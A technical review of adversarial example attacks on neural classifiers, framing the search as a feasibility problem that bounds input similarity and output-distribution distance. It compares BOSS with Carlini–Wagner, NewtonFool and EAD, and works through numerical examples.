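# Adversarial example search as a feasibility problem: bounding input similarity and output distribution distance

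## Adversarial examples and the two conditions that define a search

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "dog" or "stop sign", or files into "malicious" or "harmless". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The unaltered input is called the benign example. Researchers look for adversarial examples because attackers can use them, for instance to get malware past a filter, and because a classifier's robustness can be measured by how much alteration it withstands.

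Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, and their output is richer than a label. For an input x, the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_M for M classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i(x) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_M))

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the classes, called the predicted distribution p(x). The label is the class with the largest probability.

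*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. A targeted attack looks for an input close to the benign example that receives a label chosen by the attacker. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. It therefore has the same goal as running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result, but it takes less computation and is often less accurate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), however, uses a chosen target class only to steer the search, and counts any misclassification that results.

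### The program with two bounds

"Close" and "wrong" both need a number before anyone can check them. The version used here comes from Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia (2021), in *BOSS*. The searcher chooses a benign example x_d, a desired distribution p_d, an input distance d with a bound δ_s, and an output distance D with a bound δ_c. The task is to find an x such that

d(x, x_d) ≤ δ_s and D(p(x), p_d) ≤ δ_c.

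This is a feasibility problem, so there is no objective to maximise or minimise, and any x that meets both conditions is an equally good solution. The inputs that meet both conditions make up the feasible set. If that set is empty, no adversarial example of the specified kind exists.

The attacker chooses the desired distribution to match the goal of the attack. A targeted attack uses a one-hot distribution, with probability 1 on the target class. An attacker who wants an ambiguous output can use a soft target, such as probability 1/2 on each of two classes. An untargeted attack has no single desired distribution. The nearest equivalent is to pose M − 1 problems, one for each wrong class, and require that at least one has a solution.

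Definitions of the same form appeared earlier. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, summarise earlier work as a search for an x′ that changes the classifier's label while its difference from x stays under a bound. They then add a condition that the two-bound program lacks: the oracle, meaning whatever process supplies the true label, must give x′ the same label as x. For photographs, the oracle is a group of people. For PDF malware, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and monitors its behaviour. Without this condition, a search could turn a picture of a 3 into a real 8, and the result would count as an adversarial example.

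The two-bound program relies on the input bound to keep the true label unchanged. Wang and colleagues show that if the true label is a continuous function almost everywhere, a small enough change to the input almost never alters it, so a separate condition on the oracle's label is redundant. However, the change must be small in the features the oracle uses, and a person reading digits ignores most background pixels. A distance d that counts every pixel equally only approximates distance in those features, so the choice of d matters a good deal.

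### Fixing one quantity and optimising the other

Most attack algorithms solve an optimisation problem instead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) describes two competing objectives, minimising a loss that is low when the model is wrong and minimising the size of the perturbation. Lowering the loss makes the model more confidently wrong but tends to enlarge the perturbation. Attacks fall into two families according to which objective they turn into a constraint.

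The minimum-distance form fixes the output requirement and optimises the input:

minimise d(x, x_d) subject to x receiving a wrong label (or the target label).

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gives an early statement of this problem for images. It uses the ℓ2 distance and a target label, and requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

The maximum-loss form fixes the input requirement and optimises the output:

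maximise the loss on the true label subject to d(x, x_d) ≤ ε.

This is the inner problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which then trains the network on the worst inputs found. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) first states the problem with a general similarity function in the constraint, then narrows it to norms. *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, by Clements and Lao, starts from a targeted variant, which minimises a loss between the model's output and a desired output within the same kind of bound. Replacing that loss with D and stopping as soon as D falls to δ_c gives the two-bound program.

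Solving either kind of problem exactly shows whether the program is feasible. For example, if the smallest D reachable within δ_s of the benign example is 0.12, the program has a solution if and only if δ_c is at least 0.12. The same holds with the two distances swapped.

An attacker may not want the closest adversarial example. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) points out that a sample just across the decision threshold stops working once the defender moves the threshold slightly, and recommends samples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Wang and colleagues observe that the files found in the PDF attacks fool the detector without being minimally changed, so they fit the "find x′ such that" form rather than the minimum-distance form.

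For measuring a model, however, minimum distances are more informative. Once an attack has returned a distance for each test input, those distances give the share of inputs still correctly classified at any bound ε, and so a whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) notes that one run of a minimum-distance attack is enough for this curve, while a maximum-loss attack needs a new run for each ε. The curve matters because two models' curves can cross, so a ranking at one bound partly reflects the choice of bound. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the customary value, 17 defences for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞.

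Feasibility tests can also be used to find an optimum. Any x within 0.3 of the benign example is also within 0.4, so a "yes" at one bound implies a "yes" at every larger bound. Bisection can therefore start with a lower bound where the answer is "no" and an upper bound where it is "yes", and test the midpoint. The midpoint replaces the upper bound if the answer is "yes" and the lower bound if it is "no", so each test halves the gap.

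*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) ran this search with Reluplex, a verifier that either returns an adversarial example within the stated distance or proves that there is none. A gradient-based attack supplied the first upper value, and the search stopped when the gap fell below 0.001. The experiment aimed each of ten handwritten digits at the nine other labels, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Exact answers take a lot of computation because the decision problem is NP-complete, and under ℓ∞ only 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those 38, the average distance fell from the attack's 0.042 to a provable minimum of 0.038. The attack was close to optimal on average, but in many individual cases the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's.

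The same procedure can test a defence. On the 35 cases that finished for both this network and a copy trained on adversarial examples, the provable minimum distance was 0.039 for the original and 0.165 for the copy, an increase by a factor of 4.2. For those inputs, the result holds against any future attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) later reported computing exact minimum distances for digit images two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

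A gradient-based solver can still prove that an adversarial example exists within a bound by finding one, but its failure doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have settled in a poor local minimum. The distance it returns is therefore only an upper limit on the true minimum. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes one such solver, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack. It starts with an infinite bound, lowers the bound for as long as the current input is adversarial, and between these steps uses the gradient to move the input towards the adversarial region within the bound.

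Other attacks search over a weight c instead of a bound. They minimise c · d(x, x_d) plus a loss, and Carlini and Wagner describe adjusting c by bisection to get the closest adversarial example the method can find. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* notes that such a penalty would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. The loss is not convex for neural networks, so the answer is an approximation.

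### Distances between inputs

Take two inputs x and y with n entries each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The common distances are:

- ℓ1: the sum of |x_i − y_i| over all entries.
- ℓ2: the square root of the sum of (x_i − y_i)², the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞: the largest single |x_i − y_i|.
- Mean squared error: the sum of (x_i − y_i)², divided by n.

According to *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), ℓ1 encourages localised changes, ℓ2 encourages small changes that are less localised, and ℓ∞ encourages changes spread evenly at the lowest possible magnitude. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) also includes mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by n, so bounding it by δ allows the same inputs as bounding the ℓ2 distance by √(nδ).

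The choice of distance can change which of two images is closer to the original. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ1 distance of 78.4, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.01. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and a mean squared error of about 0.0013. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times larger under ℓ∞ but smaller under the other three measures.

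None of these formulas accounts for how people see. Clements and Lao divide visual similarity into composition, meaning that the picture still has the defining elements of the original, and fidelity, meaning that it still looks like a natural image. They argue that ℓp distances preserve composition fairly well but fidelity poorly, so the noise is visible when an attack needs a large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner also say that no distance measures perceived similarity perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

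The structural similarity index, SSIM, is a popular alternative. It compares two images A and B patch by patch, using the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ_AB in a weighted window of 11 × 11 pixels:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂))

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The final SSIM score is the average over all positions. It ranges from almost −1 to 1, the score for identical images, so the distance 1 − SSIM ranges from 0 to almost 2.

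*Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives cases where SSIM disagrees with human perception. A black image and one at grey level 2 out of 255 look the same but score about 0.62, while the same two-level difference near white scores almost exactly 1. A mid-grey image and a fine black-and-white checkerboard score 0.0036, although a viewer may be unable to tell them apart on a screen with high pixel density. People commonly convert images to greyscale before computing SSIM, so visibly different colours of equal brightness can score above 0.99. A bound on 1 − SSIM is therefore stricter in dark regions than in bright ones and barely restricts some colour changes.

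LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares images inside a neural network trained to classify pictures. As *E-LPIPS* (2019) sets it out, the calculation runs both images through the network and reads off the activations at several layers. It scales the activations at each position to unit length, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and takes the squared ℓ2 distance. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

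d(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_{i,j} ‖w_l ⊙ (x̂_{ij}^l − ŷ_{ij}^l)‖²

Here x̂ and ŷ are the scaled activations, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights w_l are fitted so that the distance matches human judgements of which of two image patches is closer to a third. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang and Isola, 2018) found that, on a large set of such judgements, distances of this kind beat all earlier measures by wide margins, whichever network supplied the features. A drawback is that d itself now contains a neural network.

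### Distances between distributions

On the output side, write p_i for the predicted probability of class i and q_i for the desired one. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same group of classes. For a one-hot target on class t, the distance is 1 − p_t, where p_t is the model's probability for t, so a bound below 0.5 guarantees that the model predicts t.

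The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average log-ratio, and its value depends on which distribution comes first:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) and KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

With a one-hot target q, KL(q‖p) is −log p_t, the cross-entropy loss used in training. The reverse direction, KL(p‖q), is infinite for every input. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) notes that the formula has no finite value if the second distribution has a zero where the first does not, and softmax probabilities are never exactly zero. The feasible set is therefore empty however large δ_c is. A soft target with some probability on every class avoids the problem.

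The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because the midpoint distribution is zero only where both distributions are zero. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, gives its maximum as log 2 and notes that its square root is a metric, meaning that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This square root is called the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, it lies between 0 and 1, the convention in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

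Inequalities in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) tie these measures together. Rewritten for total variation as defined above, and with natural logarithms, they read

TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV · log 2.

The divergence and the total variation are zero in the same cases, but near zero the divergence can be as small as the square of the total variation. A threshold for one therefore cannot be used for the other without conversion.

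### A worked example with two variables

Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. The probability of class A is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where the logit is z = 2x1 + x2. The benign example is (−1, 0). Its logit is −2, so class A has probability 0.119 and the label is B. The desired distribution is (0.5, 0.5), and the output distribution must be within a total variation distance of 0.1 from it.

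With two classes, total variation is the gap between the probability of A and 0.5. The output condition therefore requires a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which means a logit between −0.405 and 0.405. The points that meet this condition form a diagonal strip in the plane of x1 and x2. The benign example lies outside the strip, and its logit must rise by 1.595 to reach the near edge.

The distance to that edge depends on how much the logit can rise per unit of distance. Under ℓ1, the largest rise is 2, from changing only x1, which has the larger weight. Under ℓ2, it is √5, about 2.24, from moving in the direction proportional to the weights. Under ℓ∞, it is 3, because both variables can change by the full unit.

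| Input distance | Distance to nearest feasible point | Change in x1 | Change in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

So the nearest adversarial example is different under each of the three distances, even with the same model, benign example and output condition. Whether the feasible set is empty depends on both the threshold and the distance. At δ_s = 0.75, it is empty under ℓ1 but not under ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

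The feasible set is also empty under ℓ∞ with δ_s = 0.5. Changing both variables can raise the logit by at most 1.5, to −0.5. Class A then has a probability of 0.378, and the total variation distance is 0.122, above the permitted 0.1. Widening the input bound to 0.54 or the output bound to 0.13 would make an adversarial example possible.

Bisection finds the boundary without the algebra. Starting with the interval from 0 to 1, bisection gets "no" at 0.5, "yes" at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and "no" at 0.53125. After these five tests, the minimum is known to lie between 0.531 and 0.563. The exact value is 0.5315.

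The two usual forms give different points on the same model. The minimum-distance form, with misclassification as its constraint, must bring the logit to 0, where the label flips, which takes an ℓ∞ distance of 0.67. The maximum-loss form, with an ℓ∞ bound of 1, raises the logit to 1 and the probability of A to 0.73. The resulting point is clearly misclassified, but it lies beyond the strip and fails the output condition, even though feasible points exist well within the bound.

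Changing the output distance while keeping the bound at 0.1 alters the problem again. The benign example's total variation from the desired distribution is 0.381 and its Jensen–Shannon distance to base 2 is 0.359, both above the bound. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence in natural logarithms is only 0.090, so with that choice of D the benign example already satisfies both conditions and the search ends without changing anything.

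## The BOSS program: bounding image similarity and output distance together

Alkhouri and colleagues call the two-bound program Bidirectional One-Shot Synthesis, or BOSS. "Bidirectional" refers to the conditions on both the classifier's input and its output, and "one-shot" means that the method needs only one reference image and no training set. A first version of their paper appeared in 2021, and a shorter one with some new experiments appeared in 2022. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, so they use a search method that may fail to find a feasible image.

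### Distances and desired distributions

For images, Alkhouri and colleagues set d = 1 − SSIM. They decided against LPIPS because its value depends on the network that supplies the features. Their definition requires d to be between 0 and 1. Although 1 − SSIM can exceed 1, this makes no difference when the bound on d is below 1.

For D they use what they call the "Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence distance", which could mean either the divergence or its square root. Their results show that it is the square root. In a targeted test on handwritten digits, the target class had an average probability of 0.875, and the reported average D was 0.25. For an output with that probability, the base-2 divergence from the one-hot target is only 0.066, while its square root is 0.256.

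The desired distribution p_d sets the purpose of the attack. The table lists the paper's four kinds of p_d for a ten-class classifier. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from p_d to an output that puts probability 1 on the true label, which is roughly what a confident classifier outputs before the attack.

| Purpose | Desired distribution | Starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1 on the target class | 1.00 |
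| Confidence reduction to 0.6 | 0.6 on the true label, 0.044 on each other class | 0.49 |
| Boundary between the true label and one other class | 0.5 on each of the two | 0.56 |
| Uniform | 0.1 on every class | 0.87 |

Confidence reduction puts a chosen confidence c_d on the true label and divides the rest equally among the other M − 1 classes, so each gets (1 − c_d)/(M − 1). A boundary example divides the probability equally among any chosen set of classes. In the uniform case, that set contains every class.

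The chosen set need not include the true label. The first version of the paper gives the example of making a classifier read a stop sign as "yield" or "speed limit" with equal probability. Here p_d puts 0.5 on each of these labels and 0 on "stop", so a confident, correct output starts at the maximum distance of 1. An attack whose only goal is a wrong label could not specify this outcome.

The benign example can be chosen just as freely. It can even come from outside the classifier's domain, such as a picture of a shirt when the goal is for a digit classifier to output "5" with high confidence.

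### The algorithm

A generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into an image. Generators usually learn from thousands of pictures, but here the generator g starts untrained and only has to produce one image. Its input z is a list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. Since z stays the same throughout, the image x = g(z) depends only on the generator's weights, φ. Feeding x into the classifier joins the two networks into one, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

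1. Adjust φ by gradient descent to reduce L_g(x, x_d) + λ · L_h(p(x), p_d), leaving the classifier's own weights unchanged.
2. Produce the new image x and compute d(x, x_d) and D(p(x), p_d).
3. Stop if both are within their bounds, or if the number of iterations has reached its limit.
4. Otherwise update λ and return to step 1.

The search starts from a meaningless image and approaches the benign example, while many attacks start at the benign example and move away. In the first version, Alkhouri and colleagues plotted d and D during confidence reduction on digits, with the exit test switched off. Both distances fell over the iterations, and on average both were within their bounds after the fifth step.

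*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) had already used generators for attacks, training networks to turn an input into an adversarial example. The training objective also covered the classifier's outputs, which had to give the target class but otherwise change as little as possible. Such a network needs training data but can then process new images quickly, whereas BOSS needs no training data but fits a new generator to every image.

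The two quantities in step 1 are surrogate losses for the distances that step 3 checks. L_g is the mean squared error between the two images, and L_h is the cross-entropy, −Σ q_i log p_i, where q_i is the desired probability of class i. Each loss reaches its minimum at the same point as the corresponding distance, where x equals x_d or p(x) equals p_d. Away from that point, a loss and its distance can rank two candidates differently. For example, a faint pattern on a black background adds little to the squared error but greatly lowers SSIM. The generator can therefore reduce its loss without getting closer to the feasible set. An image that passes the exit test is still a solution, because the test uses d and D themselves.

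The weight λ decides how much the output counts compared with the image. It starts at λ⁰ = 0.001 and changes after every iteration:

λ ← max(0, λ − λ⁰ · (δ_c/D) · sign(δ_c/D − 1))

The sign is −1 when D is above its bound, so λ rises, and +1 when D is below, so λ falls. With δ_c = 0.2, an output at distance 0.25 raises λ by 0.0008, but one at distance 0.8 raises it by only 0.00025. The increase gets smaller as the violation gets larger, which is odd for a rule meant to enforce the bound. An output at distance 0.1 lowers λ by 0.002, more than its starting value. If λ reaches zero, the generator is optimized only for image similarity until D exceeds its bound again.

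The small increases may still be enough, since λ keeps growing as long as D is too large. The update also ignores d, so if both conditions fail, λ increases even when the image is much further from its bound than the output is.

The first version of the paper extends the method to several classifiers at once. Each one has its own desired distribution, output bound and weight, and a single image has to satisfy every classifier's bound. Adding a classifier can only shrink the feasible set. In 100 trials with two digit classifiers, images that gave both classifiers the same wrong label had a slightly higher SSIM than images that gave them different wrong labels.

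### Confidence reduction and NewtonFool

Some systems act on a classification only if its confidence is above a threshold. An attacker can disable such a system by lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label below that threshold, while leaving the label unchanged. Alkhouri and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a desired confidence of 0.6, δ_c = 0.2 and δ_s = 0.85.

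The last figure makes sense only as a minimum SSIM of 0.85, which corresponds to δ_s = 0.15 in the definition. Taken literally, it would allow 1 − SSIM to be as high as 0.85, so an image with an SSIM of 0.15 would pass. The average SSIM in the results was 0.879.

They compared BOSS with an attack called NewtonFool:

| | Accuracy | Confidence in true label | SSIM | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
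| Unaltered images | 98.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.03 |
| BOSS | 98.1% | 66.7% | 87.9% | 0.19 |
| NewtonFool | 75.5% | 67.9% | 97.0% | 0.48 |

BOSS and NewtonFool lowered confidence to about the same level. BOSS left accuracy unchanged and met the output bound on average, whereas NewtonFool reduced accuracy and ended far outside the bound. Alkhouri and colleagues count the loss of accuracy as a failure of NewtonFool.

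NewtonFool has a different purpose, however. Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, designed it to make a classifier give up the correct label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks, likewise lists it as untargeted. At each step, NewtonFool treats the probability p of the original label as a linear function of the image. If g is the gradient of p, the smallest ℓ2 change that lowers p by an amount s is −s · g/‖g‖². The algorithm picks

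s = min(η · ‖x_d‖ · ‖g‖, p − 1/M)

and repeats the step from the new image. The first term limits the length of each step to a fraction η of the length of the original image. The second keeps the algorithm from aiming below 1/M, since a class with a probability below that level cannot be the largest of M classes. Suppose that p is 0.9, there are ten classes, the image has length 9, the gradient has length 0.5 and η is 0.01. The two terms are then 0.045 and 0.8, so the step aims to bring p down to 0.855.

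In the original experiments, NewtonFool changed the label of all 5,000 digit images and all 1,200 traffic signs tested. On the digits, the average confidence in the original label fell from 0.926 to 0.400. By that standard, lowering accuracy only from 98.1% to 75.5% is a poor result. NewtonFool was therefore a weak baseline here even for changing labels, and it was not designed for the task in the table.

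NewtonFool's output distance of 0.48 mostly reflects where the lost probability went. The desired distribution, p_d, spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over nine classes, which NewtonFool is not designed to do. An output with 0.6 on the true label and 0.4 on one other class has the desired confidence, but its Jensen–Shannon distance from p_d is 0.54, larger than the 0.49 of a fully confident output. An attacker who only wants the confidence to fall below a threshold would not care about this difference and would prefer NewtonFool's much higher SSIM.

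The 0.03 for unaltered images probably measures the distance from a one-hot distribution on the true label, so it does not belong in the same column as the other two figures. It cannot be a distance from the same p_d, because an output with 99.1% on the true label is about 0.46 from p_d.

BOSS's averages are only slightly inside both bounds, with an SSIM of 0.879 (minimum 0.85) and an output distance of 0.19 (maximum 0.2). This is expected, since BOSS stops at the first feasible image. Its lower SSIM therefore doesn't show that it was unable to match NewtonFool's similarity to the original.

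### The Carlini–Wagner attack and its margin

For targeted attacks, the main comparison is with the attack from Carlini and Wagner. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖x − x_d‖² + c · f(x),

where f depends on the logits z_i and the target class t:

f(x) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. While the target's logit is below this maximum, f is positive, and lowering f narrows the gap. The parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the maximum before f stops falling. Suppose the target's logit is 7 and the highest other logit is 5. With κ = 0, f is already at its minimum of 0, so the optimiser can work on bringing x closer to x_d. With κ = 10, f is −2 and keeps falling as the target's lead grows, until the lead reaches 10.

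A lead of κ makes the target exp(κ) times as probable as the runner-up. At κ = 10, that factor is about 22,000, so with ten classes the target has a probability of at least 0.9996. At κ = 0, the target only has to be as probable as the runner-up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that such examples are fragile, because another slight change can undo the misclassification.

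Carlini and Wagner used large margins to make examples that also fool models other than the one under attack. They trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and varied the margin, κ. The share of examples that carried over to the second classifier rose linearly with κ, reaching close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second classifier had a defence called defensive distillation, the attack needed κ = 40 for the same result.

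Both κ and δ_c control how confident the model must be in the wrong answer, but κ sets only the margin between the target class and the next most likely class. It cannot be used to require equal probabilities for "yield" and "speed limit", or a specific confidence in the true label.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The attack guarantees this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, which can take any value. The binary search over c looks for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. In tests on digits, using this c gave a distance within 5% of the best achievable with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% of the best in 98% of cases.

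The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent reduces that change while another pixel's change grows, and ends up alternating between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a limit τ, and lower τ by 10% each time all changes are below it.

They also compared seven candidates for f, including the cross-entropy that BOSS uses. They rank cross-entropy the worst because the loss changes very slowly near the original image and quickly further away, so no single value of the weight c suits the whole search. But cross-entropy did better in their results than this ranking suggests. For randomly chosen targets on digits, it succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distance of 4.35 against 3.47 for the function that became the basis of the attack. Three of the other candidates failed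 in many cases. BOSS changes λ during the search, which should ease the problem of a fixed weight, although the small steps far from the target limit how quickly it can adapt.

### Targeted attacks compared

In the first version of the paper, both BOSS and Carlini–Wagner reached the target label on every digit image. BOSS had a higher SSIM (0.868 against 0.838) and took 19 seconds per image instead of 32. The Carlini–Wagner images produced much more confident errors, with an average probability of 98.2% against 87.5% and an output distance of 0.06 against 0.25. More confidence generally requires a larger change to the image, so the SSIM scores do not show which method is better at finding similar images.

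The choice of SSIM probably also affected the result, because digit images are mostly black and SSIM penalizes changes more heavily in dark areas. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead keeps the ℓ2 distance small, which allows faint changes anywhere in the image.

The 2022 version has a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It includes the attack from *EAD* (2017), which penalises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance known as an elastic net. The two EAD rows use different distances to select the final example, and the three BOSS rows use different surrogate losses on the image side. All distances, SSIM scores, confidences and times are averages.

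| Attack | Success | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | SSIM | Confidence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0 | 99.55% | 0.42 | 0.052 | 0.997 | 0.44 | 97.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, κ = 10 | 95.24% | 0.78 | 0.091 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 95.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, κ = 0 | 99.55% | 1.08 | 0.119 | 0.978 | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, κ = 10 | 96.82% | 1.91 | 0.168 | 0.9999 | 0.997 | 0.9 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 0.44 | 0.089 | 0.996 | 0.40 | 142.0 |
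| EAD, ℓ1 rule | 100% | 0.56 | 0.173 | 0.994 | 0.38 | 142.4 |
| BOSS, squared error | 100% | 1.16 | 0.105 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 16.6 |
| BOSS, Huber | 100% | 1.15 | 0.108 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 21.6 |
| BOSS, log-cosh | 100% | 1.11 | 0.104 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 21.2 |

Alkhouri and colleagues conclude that their attacks outperform or match the state of the art. The table supports this conclusion for some columns and some pairs of rows, but not for others.

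EAD and the κ = 0 version of Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 stay much closer to the original image than BOSS does, but they give the target class a probability of only about 0.4. The Jensen–Shannon distance from the one-hot distribution is about 0.60 when the target's probability is 0.44, and about 0.10 when it is 0.98. The typical BOSS output would meet a bound of δ_c = 0.2 and the outputs of the other two attacks would not, so those attacks solve an easier problem.

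The fairest comparison for BOSS is Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 with κ = 10, which has about the same confidence but finds images more similar to the originals. Its average ℓ2 distance is 0.78, while that of BOSS with squared error is 1.16, or 49% higher. For a 32 × 32 image with three colour values per pixel, these distances correspond to typical changes of about 3.6 and 5.3 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini–Wagner also has the better SSIM, 0.989 against 0.982, even though BOSS tests SSIM and Carlini–Wagner doesn't use it.

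BOSS has a higher success rate than Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, 100% against 95.24%, but the evidence for a real difference is thin. The unrounded figure in the paper, 95.2381%, is 20/21 to four decimal places, or 60 out of 63, and the 96.82% for the ℓ∞ attack fits 61 out of 63. Both κ = 10 rows are therefore probably based on 63 cases, which would be seven images with nine wrong labels each, and the gap between BOSS and Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 would be three failures. The κ = 0 rows must come from a different number of cases, because no whole number out of 63 gives 99.55%.

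The attack can also fail at κ = 10 even when the target label is attainable, because it requires a large margin as well as the label. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success for their ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, with an average distance of 0.33 for random targets.

The ℓ∞ rows look unreliable. An attack that minimises the largest pixel change should do well in the ℓ∞ column, yet its average at κ = 0 is 0.119, more than twice that of the ℓ2 attack. Carlini and Wagner obtained 0.013 on their own CIFAR-10 network. The networks differ, but the ninefold gap and the run time of 0.2 seconds suggest the search stopped early or had poor settings. Cinà and colleagues warn that success rates and average distances aren't enough to tell whether an attack did poorly because of its implementation or because of the model. The SSIM of 0.9999 at κ = 10 is probably a mistake, because that row has the largest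 ℓ2 distance in the table.

These rows also complicate the claim about speed. BOSS takes roughly a fifth as long as Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 and an eighth as long as EAD, but the ℓ∞ attack finishes in under a second. According to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the Carlini–Wagner attack can run faster with a fixed c instead of searching for one. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact run times because they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none. They had made their ℓ2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by processing hundreds of images simultaneously, but had not done the same for the other attacks.

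The three BOSS variants gave almost identical results, but this is weak evidence that the choice of surrogate loss hardly matters, because the three losses have practically the same shape for pixel changes this small. Huber loss with the usual settings and log-cosh loss are both about half the squared difference when the difference is small, and the largest pixel changes here averaged about 0.1. A loss based on SSIM, or one based on the Jensen–Shannon distance in place of cross-entropy, would have shown more about the disadvantage of minimising one quantity and testing another.

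A direct test of the program would give every attack the same d, D, δ_s and δ_c and count how often each finds a feasible image. BOSS stops as soon as it meets its bounds, while Carlini–Wagner keeps searching for a closer image, so their average distances partly reflect different stopping rules. Tightening δ_s until BOSS fails would show how close to the original it can get.

### Later work

The method has attracted little visible follow-up. A University of Colorado record lists no citations of the 2022 paper by Alkhouri and colleagues, though citation counts vary by database.

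*MiniFool* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers of physics data that also accounts for both input changes and the output score. The attacker sets a target score, and the algorithm minimises a quantity that includes the squared change to each input feature relative to that feature's measurement uncertainty. Features measured less precisely can therefore change more for the same penalty. Multiplying all the uncertainties by an attack parameter weakens or strengthens this penalty, and repeating the minimisation for different values of the parameter shows how the best achievable score changes for each recorded event. A BOSS run shows only whether it found an image for one pair of bounds, so plotting a similar curve would take a separate search at each value of δ_s.

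## A ten-class example: how the output distance changes what counts as success

Given a ten-class classifier, a benign example and an input bound, the attacker still has to choose an output distance D and a bound δ_c. The same output can count as a success under one choice and a failure under another, and how much the choice matters depends on the desired distribution. The ten-class figures here are calculated from the definitions of the distances, not taken from an experiment. Jensen–Shannon values use base-2 logarithms, and Kullback–Leibler values use natural ones.

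### One-hot targets

With a one-hot target on class t, total variation (1 − p_t) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to prediction (−ln p_t) depend only on p_t, the predicted probability of that class. So does the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each wrong class has probability p_i in the prediction, 0 in the target and p_i/2 in the midpoint, so it contributes p_i/2. Together the wrong classes contribute (1 − p_t)/2, however the probability is split among them. The whole divergence simplifies to

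JS = 1 + ½ p_t log₂ p_t − ½ (1 + p_t) log₂(1 + p_t)

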